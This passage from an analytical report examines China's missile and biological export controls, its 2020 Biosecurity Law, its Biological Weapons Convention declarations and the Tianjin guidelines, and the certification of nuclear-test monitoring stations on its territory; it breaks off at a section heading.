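| 2000: no help "in any way" with nuclear-capable ballistic missiles | A general duty of "strict control" to prevent proliferation |
| 2000: public list and compulsory licences | Included |
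| 2000: weigh the buyer, the use and the risk of diversion | Exporters supply certificates; no criteria for the decision |
| 2000: special scrutiny for countries developing such missiles | No rule for particular countries; catch-all control for direct use |

The arms export rules set conditions for Part I goods. China's State Council Information Office said in 2003 that an export must serve the buyer's legitimate self-defence, must not harm regional or world peace, and must not interfere in the buyer's internal affairs. Officials could approve the export of a long-range missile to a friendly government under these conditions, because almost any buyer can claim self-defence. China would then break its 1994 promise, but the exporter would have a valid licence and would not break Chinese law. By contrast, the State Council wrote China's 1996 nuclear pledge into the 1997 regulations as a prohibition.

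A presumption of denial would also have helped the officials who review exports, because a company with powerful supporters would have had to justify an exception. Under case-by-case review, officials who object to a sale have to make the case against it.

Washington welcomed the regulations cautiously. Boucher called them a "potentially important step", according to the Arms Control Association. Doubts about enforcement continued, and in September 2003 the United States imposed missile sanctions on NORINCO, a large state defence company. China's 2024 general dual-use regulation replaced the 2002 rules for missile-related dual-use goods, according to CSET's *China dual use export control regulation*.

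### The application to join the regime

China applied to join the MTCR in July 2004, shortly after it entered the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Like that group, the MTCR admits members by consensus. The members could not agree on China's application at their meeting in Seoul that October, and in Madrid in September 2005 they decided not to take it up.

China's published rules met much of the regime's standard, but China was not admitted. US and British officials told the Arms Control Association that the obstacle was China's implementation of its export control pledges. Russia and the United Kingdom were more willing than the United States to credit China with progress, but all the members believed it still had to do much more to block sensitive exports.

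Membership in the regime might give China a stake in rules it has long described as belonging to other countries. Wolfsthal warned in 1994 that admitting a China still committed to missile sales would lower the regime's standards. Membership would also have given China a veto, as joining the Nuclear Suppliers Group did.

Medeiros (2001) observed in *Rebuilding Bilateral Consensus* that China implicitly linked its position on the MTCR to American plans to provide missile defences to Taiwan. This gave China a reason to keep its commitments loose before 2004, so that it could tighten or relax them as relations with Washington changed.

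The members of the Missile Technology Control Regime had still not admitted China by January 2015, according to the Congressional Research Service. In 2014, a State Department official said that China's economy remained the "primary source of supply" of high technology and materials for programmes in Iran and North Korea. That complaint covers what companies in China ship as well as what the government licenses, so it could be true even if Beijing approved none of the sales. China says it has always handled missile exports prudently and controls them by law. In 2025, 21 years after China applied to join, its Foreign Ministry still reported only that China maintains contacts with the regime.

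## The 2002 biological export regulations and the 2020 Biosecurity Law

China joined the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) in 1984 but had no regulation on biological exports until October 2002, two months after it published its missile rules. At home, it relied on a patchwork of health and farming rules until the Biosecurity Law took effect in 2021.

### Eighteen years without an export rule

The Biological Weapons Convention put little pressure on China to adopt national measures quickly, because it sets no deadline for them and has no inspectorate. The Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, required China to declare data about its industry, so officials needed new powers before that treaty took effect.

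China also had older rules on dangerous microbes. In a 2004 report to the UN's 1540 Committee, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs listed rules dating back to 1980 on bacteria collections, veterinary medicines, infectious diseases and quarantine. Only institutes designated by the Ministry of Health could store medical cultures. An ordinary company would have struggled to obtain an anthrax strain legally, let alone sell one abroad. But these rules dealt with microbes, vaccines and similar products, and the report's summary of them does not mention fermenters or freeze-dryers, which a weapons programme would also need.

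Direct state control of foreign trade could fill that gap until the economy opened up. China's State Council Information Office identified the country's entry into the World Trade Organization in December 2001 as a turning point.

In October 2002 the government issued its biological and chemical export rules together. It also revised its arms export rules, according to the Arms Control Association's *China Issues Chem-Bio Export Control Laws*. In its *Statement on National Implementation Measures* (2003), the Foreign Ministry told other BWC parties that the aim was to reinforce the "effectiveness and legalization" of biological export controls. The timing suggests that the biological rules were part of a general overhaul of export law and that the Convention was not their immediate cause.

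### What the 2002 regulations controlled

The State Council's *Regulations on Export Control of Dual-Use Biological Agents* (2002) took effect on 1 December 2002. They covered gifts, exhibitions, technical assistance and scientific exchanges as well as sales. The control list had two parts, and officials had more time to review the more dangerous items in Part II.

| | Part I | Part II |
|---|---|---|
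| Time for a decision | 15 working days | 45 working days |
| Human pathogens, including those shared with animals | 13 entries, such as tetanus and Legionella bacteria | 37 entries, such as anthrax, plague, Ebola and smallpox |
| Animal pathogens | None | 16 entries, such as foot-and-mouth disease |
| Plant pathogens | 5 entries | 8 entries |
| Toxins | None | 17 entries, such as botulinum toxins |
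| Equipment | Certain small fermenters, clean-air rooms and machines for coating microbes in tiny capsules | Larger fermenters, high-containment laboratories, separators, filters, freeze-dryers, protective equipment and aerosol test chambers |

The list also covered genetic material linked to a listed microbe's ability to cause disease, and technology for developing or producing listed items. It exempted vaccines, approved human medicines containing listed toxins, basic scientific research and knowledge already in the public domain. Ricin, a poison from castor beans, was not on the list, probably because the 1995 chemical regulations already controlled it as a Schedule 1 chemical.

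The buyer had to promise not to use the goods for biological weapons, in addition to making the usual promises about changes of use and resale. The regulations did not require the buyer's country to belong to the BWC. The nuclear export regulations relied on international safeguards in the importing country, but no inspectorate existed to check the promises made by buyers of biological goods.

Article 16 prohibited the export of any item, listed or unlisted, if the exporter knew or should have known that the buyer would use it "directly" for biological weapons. The regulations lacked the broader catch-all control that the Foreign Ministry described in its 2004 report. An exporter who only had suspicions could therefore ship an unlisted item without seeking approval, unless officials had placed that item under temporary control.

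The penalties were also weaker than those for missile or chemical exports. For unlicensed exports not serious enough to prosecute, China's State Council set a fine of 50,000 to 250,000 yuan (at most about $30,000 at the time), regardless of the value of the sale. Losing the right to trade abroad would have hurt a large exporter far more.

The foreign trade ministry could amend the list with the State Council's approval, and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says it was updated in 2006. The list remained separate until December 2024, when the general dual-use regulation, which has a single list, replaced the biological rules.

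### Exporting a fermenter

Suppose that in 2005 a Chinese manufacturer agreed to sell a vaccine company abroad a 200-litre fermenter, a tank for growing microbes under controlled conditions. The same model could produce a vaccine or a weapons agent.

The manufacturer first had to check the list. Part II covered fermenters of 20 litres or more that could grow pathogens or produce toxins without releasing aerosols (fine airborne particles). A brewer's open tank would not meet that description, so the company had to consider design as well as size. A buyer could not necessarily avoid the rules by ordering several small fermenters, because Part I covered models under 100 litres, with "special emphasis" on combined orders and linked systems.

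If the fermenter was on the list, the manufacturer had to register with the Ministry of Commerce as an exporter of biological dual-use goods. It then applied for a licence with these documents:

- identification for its legal representative, chief managers and the staff handling the deal
- the contract and the fermenter's technical specifications
- a certificate naming the end user and the purpose
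- the buyer's written promises

The ministry had 45 working days to decide. It could consult the government's planning commission about the equipment, and it brought in the Foreign Ministry if the sale affected foreign policy. A sale with a significant effect on national security or the public interest went to the State Council, which had no deadline.

If the ministry approved the sale, it issued a licence and notified customs in writing. The manufacturer showed the licence at the border. The approval also covered the basic technology the buyer needed to install, run and repair the machine. If the manufacturer wanted to send a different model, it had to return the licence and apply again.

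The regulations did not provide for Chinese officials to visit the buyer after delivery. If the buyer broke its promises, the ministry had to suspend or revoke the licence, which could stop later shipments but not recover a fermenter already abroad.

A manufacturer making the same sale today would apply for a licence under the 2024 dual-use regulation. China's 2025 licensing catalogue requires a licence for every item it covers, including items listed without a customs code. An exporter therefore cannot use a missing code as an excuse for not having a licence, though customs officers may still find such goods harder to recognise.

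The 2002 regulations covered only exports, so they would not have applied if the manufacturer had sold the fermenter to a laboratory in Shanghai. The Biosecurity Law mainly controls what people do with biological materials and equipment inside China. Under that law, a laboratory that buys "important equipment" on the government's control lists must register the purchase and report it to the authorities. Private individuals may not buy or keep such equipment.

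### How the Biosecurity Law works

The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress adopted the Biosecurity Law on 17 October 2020, and it took effect on 15 April 2021. Work on the law began before the Covid-19 pandemic. The bill was already on the Standing Committee's agenda in October 2019, according to *Biosecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*, a page on the legislature-tracking website NPC Observer. The legislature later gave the bill priority in a special plan for public health laws.

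The law has 88 articles and covers epidemics, laboratories, genetic resources, invasive species, drug-resistant microbes and biological weapons. In China Daily's English text, *Biosecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020), the central leading body for national security sets biosecurity strategy. A National Biosecurity Work Coordination Mechanism brings together the health, agriculture, science and foreign affairs departments and the military. The mechanism has its own office and expert committee, and each province must set up a similar body. The law does not name the Ministry of Commerce, which licenses biological exports, as a member of the national mechanism.

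Officials at county level and above can enter a site, question staff, copy records, seal premises and seize equipment. Unlike chemical inspections under the OPCW, these inspections are entirely domestic.

The 2020 Biosecurity Law divides biotechnology research into high, medium and low risk, according to the harm it could do to public health, industry, farming and the environment. Only organisations legally established in China may carry out high-risk or medium-risk research. They must get approval or file a record with the authorities, assess the risks, and prepare plans to control those risks and respond to emergencies. The law leaves ministries to decide which research belongs in each category.

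**Laboratories.** The authorities classify microbes by how infectious and harmful they are, and laboratories by their level of protection. A laboratory may not handle microbes that require more protection than it has. Experiments with highly dangerous microbes need a high-level laboratory and approval from the provincial or national health or agriculture authorities. The police supervise security at these laboratories, and each laboratory's director must approve everyone who enters. Individuals may not set up laboratories for pathogens.

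**Human genetic resources** include human tissue and cells as well as genetic data. The law declares state sovereignty over these resources and requires government approval to store them, send them abroad or use them in most international research. Foreign organisations may not collect or store them in China. A Chinese institute must notify the government and submit a copy of any genetic data before sharing it with a foreign partner. These rules protect a national resource as well as public safety, and the BWC does not require them.

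The law also affects trade, because its sections on genetic material and imported organisms apply at the border. A notice from China's General Administration of Customs, *海关总署公告 2022 年第 26 号* (2022), cites the law as one basis for quarantine controls on biological materials entering or leaving China. The notice matches the names of these materials, such as human nucleic acids, to customs codes.

### Penalties and later changes

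The fines in the 2020 law are much larger than those for unlicensed exports under the 2002 regulations, but they vary greatly between offences. The figures below come from China Daily's text of the law.

| Violation | Main penalty |
|---|---|
| Biotechnology research that the state prohibits | Fine of 1–10 million yuan, or 10–20 times the illegal gains if these reach 1 million; those responsible may be banned from such work for life |
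| Collection of human genetic resources by a foreign organisation | The same scale of fines |
| Collection of human genetic resources without approval by anyone else | Fine of 500,000–5 million yuan, or 5–10 times the illegal gains if these exceed 1 million |
| Buying listed equipment without registering it | Warning and a possible fine of 100,000–1 million yuan |
| Pathogen experiment in a laboratory with too little protection | Order to stop, removal of the microbes and a warning; dismissal of those responsible if serious harm follows |

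The Biosecurity Law's penalty for a laboratory that works with a deadly virus without proper containment is surprisingly mild. The law sets no fine for this, although other laws may punish it, while a foreign institute that collects tissue samples without permission faces a fine of at least 1 million yuan, about $150,000.

Much of the law depends on lists and standards from individual ministries. The Jamestown Foundation, a US research institute, expected ministries and the military to issue more detailed guidance on enforcement, according to its article *China's New Biosecurity Law Gives Limited Insight into Government Priorities*. Some rules have followed, including the customs notice and a 2022 update of the measures on storing animal pathogens. The Foreign Ministry's August 2025 list of biological rules does not include a general implementing regulation for the law.

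The Standing Committee amended the law on 26 April 2024, in a decision that also amended laws on farm technology and the protection of minors. The amendment probably followed from the 2023 government reorganisation, which moved responsibility for human genetic resources from the science ministry to the health authorities. The National People's Congress' *Biosecurity Law of the People's Republic of China (Amended in 2024)* (2024) keeps the same named members in the coordination mechanism.

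Huo, Wang and Li (2025), in *Research on legal regulations of biosafety*, argue that even the amended law lags behind gene editing and synthetic biology. They call for a faster way to update the rules and better risk assessment. The law already lets ministries revise their lists and risk categories without returning to the legislature, so the ministries may be responsible for part of the delay.

### The ban on biological weapons

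Article 61 prohibits anyone from developing, making, acquiring, storing, possessing or using biological weapons, and from inciting, financing or helping others to develop, make or acquire them. The definition in China Daily's text closely follows the BWC. It covers microbes and toxins of types and in quantities that peaceful or protective work does not require, and weapons or equipment designed to use them for hostile purposes. Because the definition does not depend on a control list, a newly engineered virus can count as a weapon.

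The law also requires government departments to publish lists of organisms, toxins, equipment and technology that terrorists or weapons makers could use. Civilian and military bodies must monitor the production, trade and transfer of these items. Another article covers the investigation and safe disposal of biological weapons left in China after past wars.

The Central Military Commission makes separate rules for the armed forces and the armed police, based on the law's principles. The law does not require the Commission to publish them. This limits what outsiders can learn from the law about China's compliance with the BWC, because the treaty also binds the military, and a secret state programme would probably involve the military.

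### Treaty duties without a specific offence

Article 61 of the Biosecurity Law now contains the clear prohibition that Article IV of the BWC calls for, but none of the law's penalties refer to it. The fines for prohibited research might apply to someone developing a weapon. For crimes, the Biosecurity Law refers to the Criminal Law, which appears to have no offence of making or possessing a biological weapon.

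Before the Biosecurity Law, the 1540 Committee mainly cited the same general articles of the Criminal Law for biological weapons as for chemical weapons. The table compares the treaty's main duties with the closest offences.

| Conduct that China must prevent | Closest criminal offence |
|---|---|
| Developing a biological weapon | None specific to development |
| Producing or stockpiling agents | Illegally making or storing infectious pathogens or toxic substances |
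| Acquiring or keeping agents | Illegally trading, storing or stealing them |
| Making equipment to deliver agents | None specific to biological weapons; general weapons offences may apply |
| Helping others to obtain weapons | Complicity or financing terrorism |
| Supplying dual-use goods abroad | Smuggling or illegal business operation |

As with chemical weapons, a prosecutor would struggle to convict someone who had only designed a biological weapon or bought equipment for one. The BWC covers diseases that attack only crops, but the pathogen offences might not, because they require a threat to public safety.

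Chinese criminal law is more specific about some other biological risks. It punishes illegally implanting gene-edited embryos. *The concept transformation and regulation adjustment of criminal law legislation* (2024), an article from Yantai University's law school, proposes further offences for reproductive cloning and for endangering the safety of pathogen laboratories.

Hong Kong, which has its own legal system, provides an example of a specific offence. Its Biological Weapons Ordinance prohibits developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring or possessing biological weapons, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment.

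## Biological weapons declarations and the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) has no inspectorate, so its members mainly rely on confidence-building measures, which are yearly forms that each government fills in about itself. The members agreed on these measures at a review conference in 1986 to reduce "ambiguities, doubts and suspicions". China has submitted its forms every year since 1989, but the United States believes that they leave out a past weapons programme.

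The BWC Implementation Support Unit, a small UN office, collects the returns and passes them to the other members. According to its *History and operation of the confidence-building measures* (2022), the unit has no mandate to analyse the returns, let alone to check them on site as the OPCW does.

A government that suspects another of developing biological weapons can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where China has a veto. The UN Secretary-General can also investigate alleged attacks, but these investigations don't cover suspicious research. China's State Council Information Office says China has nominated experts and laboratories for such investigations and hosted laboratory exercises.

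### The six forms

NTI calls the forms voluntary, but the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Guide to Participating in the Confidence-Building Measures of the Biological Weapons Convention* (2015) treats participation as a requirement, because the members decided by consensus that they "are to implement" the measures. A state that ignores them still faces no penalty. In 2021, 92 states filed the forms, about half the membership and the most in any year up to then.

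The table, based on UNODA's guide, summarises the forms and the bodies that usually hold the information. The members dropped Form D, on contacts between scientists, in 2011.

| Form | What the government reports | Usual sources |
|---|---|---|
| A, part 1 | Laboratories with the highest level of containment: owner, location, funding, size and type of work | Health, science, agriculture and defence ministries |
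| A, part 2 | Research on defence against biological weapons: aims, budget, contractors, facilities, staff and publications | Defence ministry and civil protection bodies |
| B | Unusual outbreaks of infectious disease or poisoning by toxins | Health and agriculture ministries |
| C | Policy on publishing biological research | Science and education ministries, national academies |
| E | Laws and other measures on biological weapons, trade in pathogens and laboratory safety | Justice and science ministries |
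| F | Offensive and defensive research programmes since 1 January 1946 | Defence ministry and archives |
| G | Plants that make licensed vaccines for people | Health ministry |

A full declaration can reveal a lot. For 2011, Germany reported that its army's microbiology institute in Munich had 65 staff, about €5 million in funding and no maximum-containment laboratory. It also listed the institute's publications and the groups of microbes it studied. In 1992 the United Kingdom declared that it had run an offensive programme from 1940 until the late 1950s and had made five million cattle cakes containing anthrax spores.

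The forms also have large gaps. A country with a maximum-containment laboratory does not have to list its laboratories one level below, where scientists commonly work with anthrax and plague bacteria. Form G leaves out plants that make only animal vaccines, although these plants can also grow microbes in bulk. The members have never agreed on what makes an outbreak unusual enough to report on Form B. On Form E, a government can answer "yes" or "no" without explaining how it enforces its laws.

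### How China prepares its return

In 2006 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention asked every government to name a contact point for the declarations, and China chose its Foreign Ministry. The ministry works with a group that includes the ministries of defence, science and technology, public security, agriculture and commerce, along with the National Health Commission, the customs administration and the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

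The division of work is fairly easy to infer. The health commission can provide data on outbreaks and vaccine plants, and the commerce ministry and customs know the trade rules. The Academy of Sciences runs the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which has a maximum-containment laboratory. UNODA advises contact points to bring the ministries together in January, send reminders in early February and have a full draft by mid-March. The return is due on 15 April and covers the previous calendar year.

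The Foreign Ministry depends on the defence ministry for information about military research and may have few ways to check the answers. As with the ring magnet sale, it could be unaware of what another part of the state is doing, and so send the UN an incomplete declaration in good faith.

China has filed its returns very regularly. The Implementation Support Unit counted 33 Chinese returns from 1989 to 2021, and only 11 of the 183 members had filed more. France had filed 31, India 15 and Pakistan 4. Another Chinese Foreign Ministry page dates the returns from 1988, probably because the one China filed in 1989 covered 1988.

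Each government decides whether to publish its return or restrict it to other members, as UNODA's *Confidence Building Measures* explains. Governments published 35–40% of their returns between 2017 and 2021, and China's do not appear to be among them.

Language is a further obstacle, even for governments with access to the returns. About 1% of the 437 returns from those years, or four or five, were in Chinese. China filed five, so it probably writes them in Chinese. The UN has no budget for translating returns, so a small foreign ministry may never read China's, although the United States can easily translate them.

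The public therefore has to rely on the Foreign Ministry's description of the declarations, which lists outbreaks, high-containment laboratories, legislation, defence research, publications and vaccine plants. The list does not include past programmes, the subject of Form F and of the main US complaint, but it ends with "etc." and may be incomplete.

### The failed verification protocol

The members tried to add inspections to the treaty in the 1990s. A special conference in 1994 set up the Ad Hoc Group, which began negotiating a legally binding protocol. By 2001 its chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had written a compromise text that provided for compulsory declarations, visits to declared facilities and investigations of suspected violations.

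The United States rejected the draft protocol in July 2001, arguing that it would not catch determined cheats and would expose American defence research and company secrets. The members suspended their review conference that December and ended it a year later without a final declaration.

The American objection to the protocol had some force, because a biological weapons programme can use ordinary laboratory equipment, and its staff can destroy a culture before inspectors arrive and regrow it later from a tiny sample. But even imperfect inspections would have been useful. Regular visits would have made a secret programme harder to hide and given governments a way to resolve doubts about particular sites.

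China's Foreign Ministry says China took an active part in the protocol talks and regretted their failure. The United States stopped the protocol, but China had not pushed for the most intrusive version. It was wary of far-reaching inspections and, like several developing countries, wanted the protocol to limit the export restrictions of groups such as the Australia Group. In 2016, China and Pakistan proposed a new regime for export control and international cooperation under the BWC.

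China now calls for a legally binding protocol with "an effective verification mechanism". Its 2025 white paper also supports a dedicated international agency for biological arms control and biosecurity. These positions are clear, but China gives up little by stating them while no negotiations are under way. The white paper does not specify how much notice inspectors would give, whether they could enter military laboratories or who could order an investigation. China's conduct under the Chemical Weapons Convention suggests that it would accept routine visits under detailed rules but resist giving inspectors wide discretion.

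In December 2022 the treaty's members set up a working group to consider measures to strengthen it, including legally binding ones. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) lists seven topics, including verification, transparency, national implementation and scientific developments. The group held its sixth session in Geneva in August 2025, according to CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025). CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025) reports that the schedule allotted two days of that session to confidence-building and transparency.

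China submitted a paper on verification to the group, seeking detailed discussions to prepare for "restarting multilateral negotiations". When the Foreign Ministry updated its account in April 2026, it still described this as a goal and reported no agreement on verification. The members decide by consensus. They failed to agree on a final report at their 2019 meeting, and their discussions of the forms from 2018 to 2020 produced no agreed changes.

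### The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines

China has had more success with a voluntary code for scientists. It proposed one at the BWC's 2016 review conference, and in June 2018 it held a seminar in Tianjin with the Implementation Support Unit to discuss a draft. This work led to the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for Codes of Conduct for Scientists of July 2021.

Tianjin University and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, an American research centre, developed the final text of the guidelines with the InterAcademy Partnership, a global network of science academies. Scientists from about 20 countries contributed. Chinese and American specialists agreed on the text while their governments were accusing each other of dangerous biological research.

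The guidelines are a model that universities, laboratories and professional bodies can use to write or improve their own codes. In summary, they set out ten principles:

1. **Ethical standards:** use biology for peaceful purposes and the benefit of humanity.
2. **Laws and norms:** know and obey the relevant rules, including the ban on biological weapons.
3. **Responsible conduct:** act with integrity and guard against the misuse of research.
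4. **Research subjects:** protect the welfare of people and animals.
5. **Management of research:** assess risks as well as benefits at every stage of a project.
6. **Education and training:** teach scientists about the law, ethics and biosecurity.
7. **Publication:** weigh the benefits of sharing results against the risk of misuse.
8. **Public engagement:** explain the benefits and risks of biological science to the public.
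9. **Institutions:** make research bodies, funders and regulators responsible for oversight.
10. **International cooperation:** work together on peaceful research and share good practice.

Before starting an experiment, and not just when writing up the results, a scientist who followed the fifth principle would consider whether it could make a virus more dangerous. The guidelines do not list prohibited experiments or say when a risk is too high. Leaving these out made it easier for scientists from different countries to agree, but two laboratories could make opposite decisions about the same project and both claim to follow the guidelines.

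The InterAcademy Partnership endorsed the guidelines in 2021, but it had helped to write them, so its endorsement was not fully independent. The World Health Organization later included them in its global guidance on the responsible use of the life sciences. China also circulated them as a document of the UN General Assembly.

China wanted the BWC's members to endorse the guidelines at the 2022 review conference, but the final document did not endorse them. Endorsement would have given the guidelines more political weight but would not have made them binding on laboratories.

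Little evidence shows how many laboratories use the guidelines. China's 2025 white paper credits them with a "guiding role" in responsible research, but it names no institution that changed its practice. Laboratories do not have to sign up to the guidelines or report using them, so uptake is hard to measure. The guidelines may also influence teaching or ethics reviews without anyone citing them. They are much less likely to affect a secret military programme, whose scientists would be following government orders.

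### US findings and China's response

The US State Department has questioned China's compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention since at least 1993, when it alleged in a report that China had continued its biological weapons activities after joining the treaty in 1984, according to the Arms Control Association. In its 2022 report, the department said that China carried out offensive work until 1987 and had not disclosed the full extent of that work, The Washington Times (2022) reported. If this is correct, China violated the treaty for about three years and has had more than thirty years to correct the record on Form F, which the treaty's members added in 1991.

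The Washington Times (2024) lists ricin, botulinum toxins and anthrax among the agents in the alleged programme. China maintains that it has never had an active biological weapons programme.

The department is more cautious in its findings on current research. In April 2024 it cited activities with potential weapons applications, including the "possible development of toxins for military purposes". It also expressed concern about marine toxins for the first time. The Arms Control Association's *Chemical and Biological Weapons Status at a Glance* quotes the report as referring to military research on "dual-use marine toxins". According to The Washington Times, the department said in April 2025 that such work had continued in 2024 and that China's military was using artificial intelligence in it. The department also repeated its complaint that China had failed to disclose details.

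In these findings, the department does not accuse China of having a biological weapon today. It was much more direct about Russia in 2021, when it concluded that Russia had an offensive programme and was "in violation" of the treaty, according to a bill in the U.S. Congress. The public reports on China are brief and omit the underlying intelligence, so outsiders cannot judge how strong it is.

Marine toxins show why the wording is cautious. Scientists study them to develop painkillers, tests for contaminated seafood and treatments for poisoning, and armies study them to protect soldiers. The BWC allows all of this work. Saxitoxin is also on Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention, but most other marine toxins are not on any of its Schedules.

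The two governments used to discuss these concerns directly. According to The Washington Times (2021), Chinese officials then missed a planned video meeting, citing unspecified technical problems. It was the first time in four years that China had not met US officials on the subject, and China refused again the following year. Although a missed meeting is not evidence of a weapon, consultation is one of the few ways to resolve such doubts under a treaty without inspectors.

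China says it complies fully with the BWC and accuses the United States of blocking verification since 2001. It also demands more openness about American military biological research in the United States and abroad. The Chinese and Russian foreign ministers, Wang Yi and Sergei Lavrov, raised these concerns in a joint statement on the treaty in October 2021. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Chinese officials repeated Russian questions about US-funded laboratories there. That November, China was the only country to vote with Russia in the Security Council for an investigation.

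The United States says that the Ukrainian laboratories work on public health and that it helped make them safer. In March 2022 the UN's disarmament chief told the Security Council that the UN knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine. China has a stronger case when it criticises the United States for rejecting the protocol, since inspectors could have examined both sides' accusations.

Better forms might help a little. Between 2018 and 2020, for example, the members discussed a proposal for a new form on military biomedical work in other countries. It would have covered the kind of activity that China and Russia complain about, but governments would still have reported on themselves.

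### What declarations can settle

Regular filing is weak evidence that a state's returns are complete. The Soviet Union submitted returns from the first round in 1987 while running a huge secret biological weapons programme, which Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged in 1992. China's long series of returns shows that its ministries can report every year, but the other members cannot tell from this whether the reports are complete.

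An honest government can also leave things out of its declaration by mistake. In 2012 the United Kingdom added wartime experiments with livestock diseases to its Form F after a review of archive files uncovered them. The experiments had been missing for twenty years, even though the government had already admitted to a much more serious anthrax programme.

Declarations are most useful when other governments can check them independently. They can compare a list of laboratories with satellite images, scientific papers and equipment purchases, and ask about any missing site. A false declaration also puts a government's denial on record, which makes it more damaging to that government if a defector or a leaked document later reveals the truth.

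Declarations are much weaker evidence of a laboratory's purpose. China could list a military laboratory, its budget and the toxins it studies, and the United States could still suspect that the research was for a weapon. Inspectors could not always determine the purpose either, but they could interview staff, examine records and look for equipment that defensive work does not need.

The dispute about the years before 1987 should be easier to resolve, because China could release documents and let foreign experts visit former sites. If the US account is correct, though, China would have to admit that it broke the treaty and then denied it for decades. If the account is wrong, a blank Form F will not persuade Washington, because a government hiding a programme would submit the same form.

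## Nuclear test monitoring stations in China

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) relies on instruments rather than governments' own reports, and many of the instruments are outside the country suspected of testing. China signed the treaty in 1996 and has not ratified it, but six of the 12 monitoring facilities planned for its territory now meet the network's standards.

The CTBT is not in force, but it requires its verification system to be ready on the day it takes effect. The signatories therefore set up a Preparatory Commission in November 1996 to build the system, and its staff started work in Vienna in March 1997. The Commission and its staff are generally known as the CTBTO, after the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization that will replace them once the treaty is in force.

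### What the stations record

Seismic stations detect the waves that an underground explosion sends through the earth. The primary stations do most of the detecting, and the auxiliary ones help work out an event's location, depth and size. Both of China's primary stations are arrays of nine sensors. Combining the sensors' recordings makes a weak signal stand out from background noise. *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026) explains that the gain is at best the square root of the number of sensors, or a factor of three for an array of nine.

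Infrasound stations detect very low-frequency pressure waves from explosions in the atmosphere. Radionuclide stations collect radioactive particles from the air, and some also collect noble gases, which can leak from an underground test. Only radionuclide evidence can confirm that an explosion was nuclear. The network's laboratories help identify the substances in the samples. The network also has underwater stations, but none are in China.

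The table combines the current list in the CTBTO's *Country Profiles* with the dates of certification, the CTBTO's formal approval of a station.

| Facility | Type | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Lanzhou | Radionuclide | Certified December 2016 |
| Guangzhou | Radionuclide | Certified September 2017 |
| Hailar | Primary seismic | Certified November 2017 |
| Lanzhou | Primary seismic | Certified November 2017 |
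| Beijing | Radionuclide | Certified December 2017 |
| Kunming | Infrasound | Certified 2025 |
| Sheshan | Auxiliary seismic | Installed; certification work launched October 2025 |
| Xi'an | Auxiliary seismic | Installed; certification work launched October 2025 |
| Baijiatuan | Auxiliary seismic | Installed |
| Kunming | Auxiliary seismic | Installed |
| Beijing | Infrasound | Under construction |
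| Beijing | Radionuclide laboratory | Planned |

As of February 2026, the CTBTO had certified 307 of the 337 facilities planned worldwide (91%), but only half of those planned in China.

### From site survey to live data

Engineers survey a site to check that it is suitable, then design and build the station. The CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) counts a station as installed once its equipment is in place and testing can begin. To be certified, it must meet every technical specification and performance standard. If the operator later makes a major change to the equipment, the CTBTO reviews the certification.

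At Hailar and Lanzhou, a central recording facility gathers the readings from the seismic sensors. The readings then go through the National Data Centre in Beijing to the International Data Centre in Vienna, which analyses data from the whole network and shares them with the signatories. The radionuclide stations in Beijing and Guangzhou are manual, so staff have to handle the air samples themselves.

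The four auxiliary seismic stations are the largest group still waiting for certification. Seven such stations worldwide were installed but uncertified at the end of 2025, so China's four were probably more than half of the total. Money may be part of the reason for the delay, because the host country pays to run an auxiliary station, while the CTBTO pays only to authenticate and transmit its data. On 24 October 2025, the CTBTO's head, Robert Floyd, attended a ceremony in China to launch certification work at Sheshan and Xi'an. He also handed over the certificate for the Kunming infrasound station, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Director-General of the Department of Arms Control of the Foreign Ministry* (2025).

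### Why the first certification took 20 years

The CTBTO certified its first Chinese station, the radionuclide station in Lanzhou, on 16 December 2016. Its announcement, *First station certified in China* (2016), does not explain the delay but contains some clues.

Engineering problems can't explain the last few years of delay. The Lanzhou station was already working in 2011, when it detected radioactivity from the Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan. By the time of the ceremony, five other Chinese stations were regularly sending data. China also had no deadline, because the network has to be working only when the treaty enters into force.

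The delay was probably political. Lassina Zerbo, who then headed the CTBTO, had made China a priority, choosing it for his first official visit in August 2013. When he returned for the certification ceremony, he met a vice foreign minister and General Feng Danyu, from the equipment development department of the Central Military Commission. Feng said the certification showed the outside world "China's positive attitude toward the CTBT". The military's involvement suggests it had a say in whether the stations could join an international network. It would have had reason to be careful about sending foreign governments continuous data from Chinese territory.

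Four more certifications followed within a year, which also suggests a political decision rather than technical problems. No other station was then certified for almost eight years, until Kunming.

### The operators and their legal position

Civilian bodies run the stations. According to the CTBTO's *2017* (2017), a news report on that year's certifications, Beijing's disease control centre operates the radionuclide station there, and Guangdong's environmental radiation monitoring centre operates the one in Guangzhou. Gansu's disease control authority runs the one in Lanzhou. The CTBTO set up the two primary seismic stations with the Institute of Geophysics of China's earthquake agency. These bodies already monitor earthquakes or public health, so the equipment is useful to them even if nobody tests a weapon.

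The monitoring stations have a weak legal basis. Under the general law of treaties, a state that has signed a treaty must not defeat its purpose while ratification is pending. A nuclear test would be hard to reconcile with that duty, but the duty provides little guidance on whether China must keep a data link open. The Foreign Ministry's list of domestic regulations covers chemical inspections but not the monitoring stations.

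China also has no facility agreement with the CTBTO. These agreements give the organisation legal privileges in the host country and exempt its equipment from taxes and customs duties. Of the 89 host countries, 50 have signed an agreement or similar arrangement, and 39, including China, have not. The CTBTO can work without one, and in 2025 it made maintenance visits to the Lanzhou and Guangzhou radionuclide stations. But repairs are quicker and cheaper when spare parts clear customs easily.

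The stations' day-to-day operation depends on contracts between the CTBTO and the station operators. The CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025) describes these "post-certification activity contracts" as support for running and maintaining stations after approval. These contracts caused the only serious interruption in China's data.

### The interruption of 2018 and 2019

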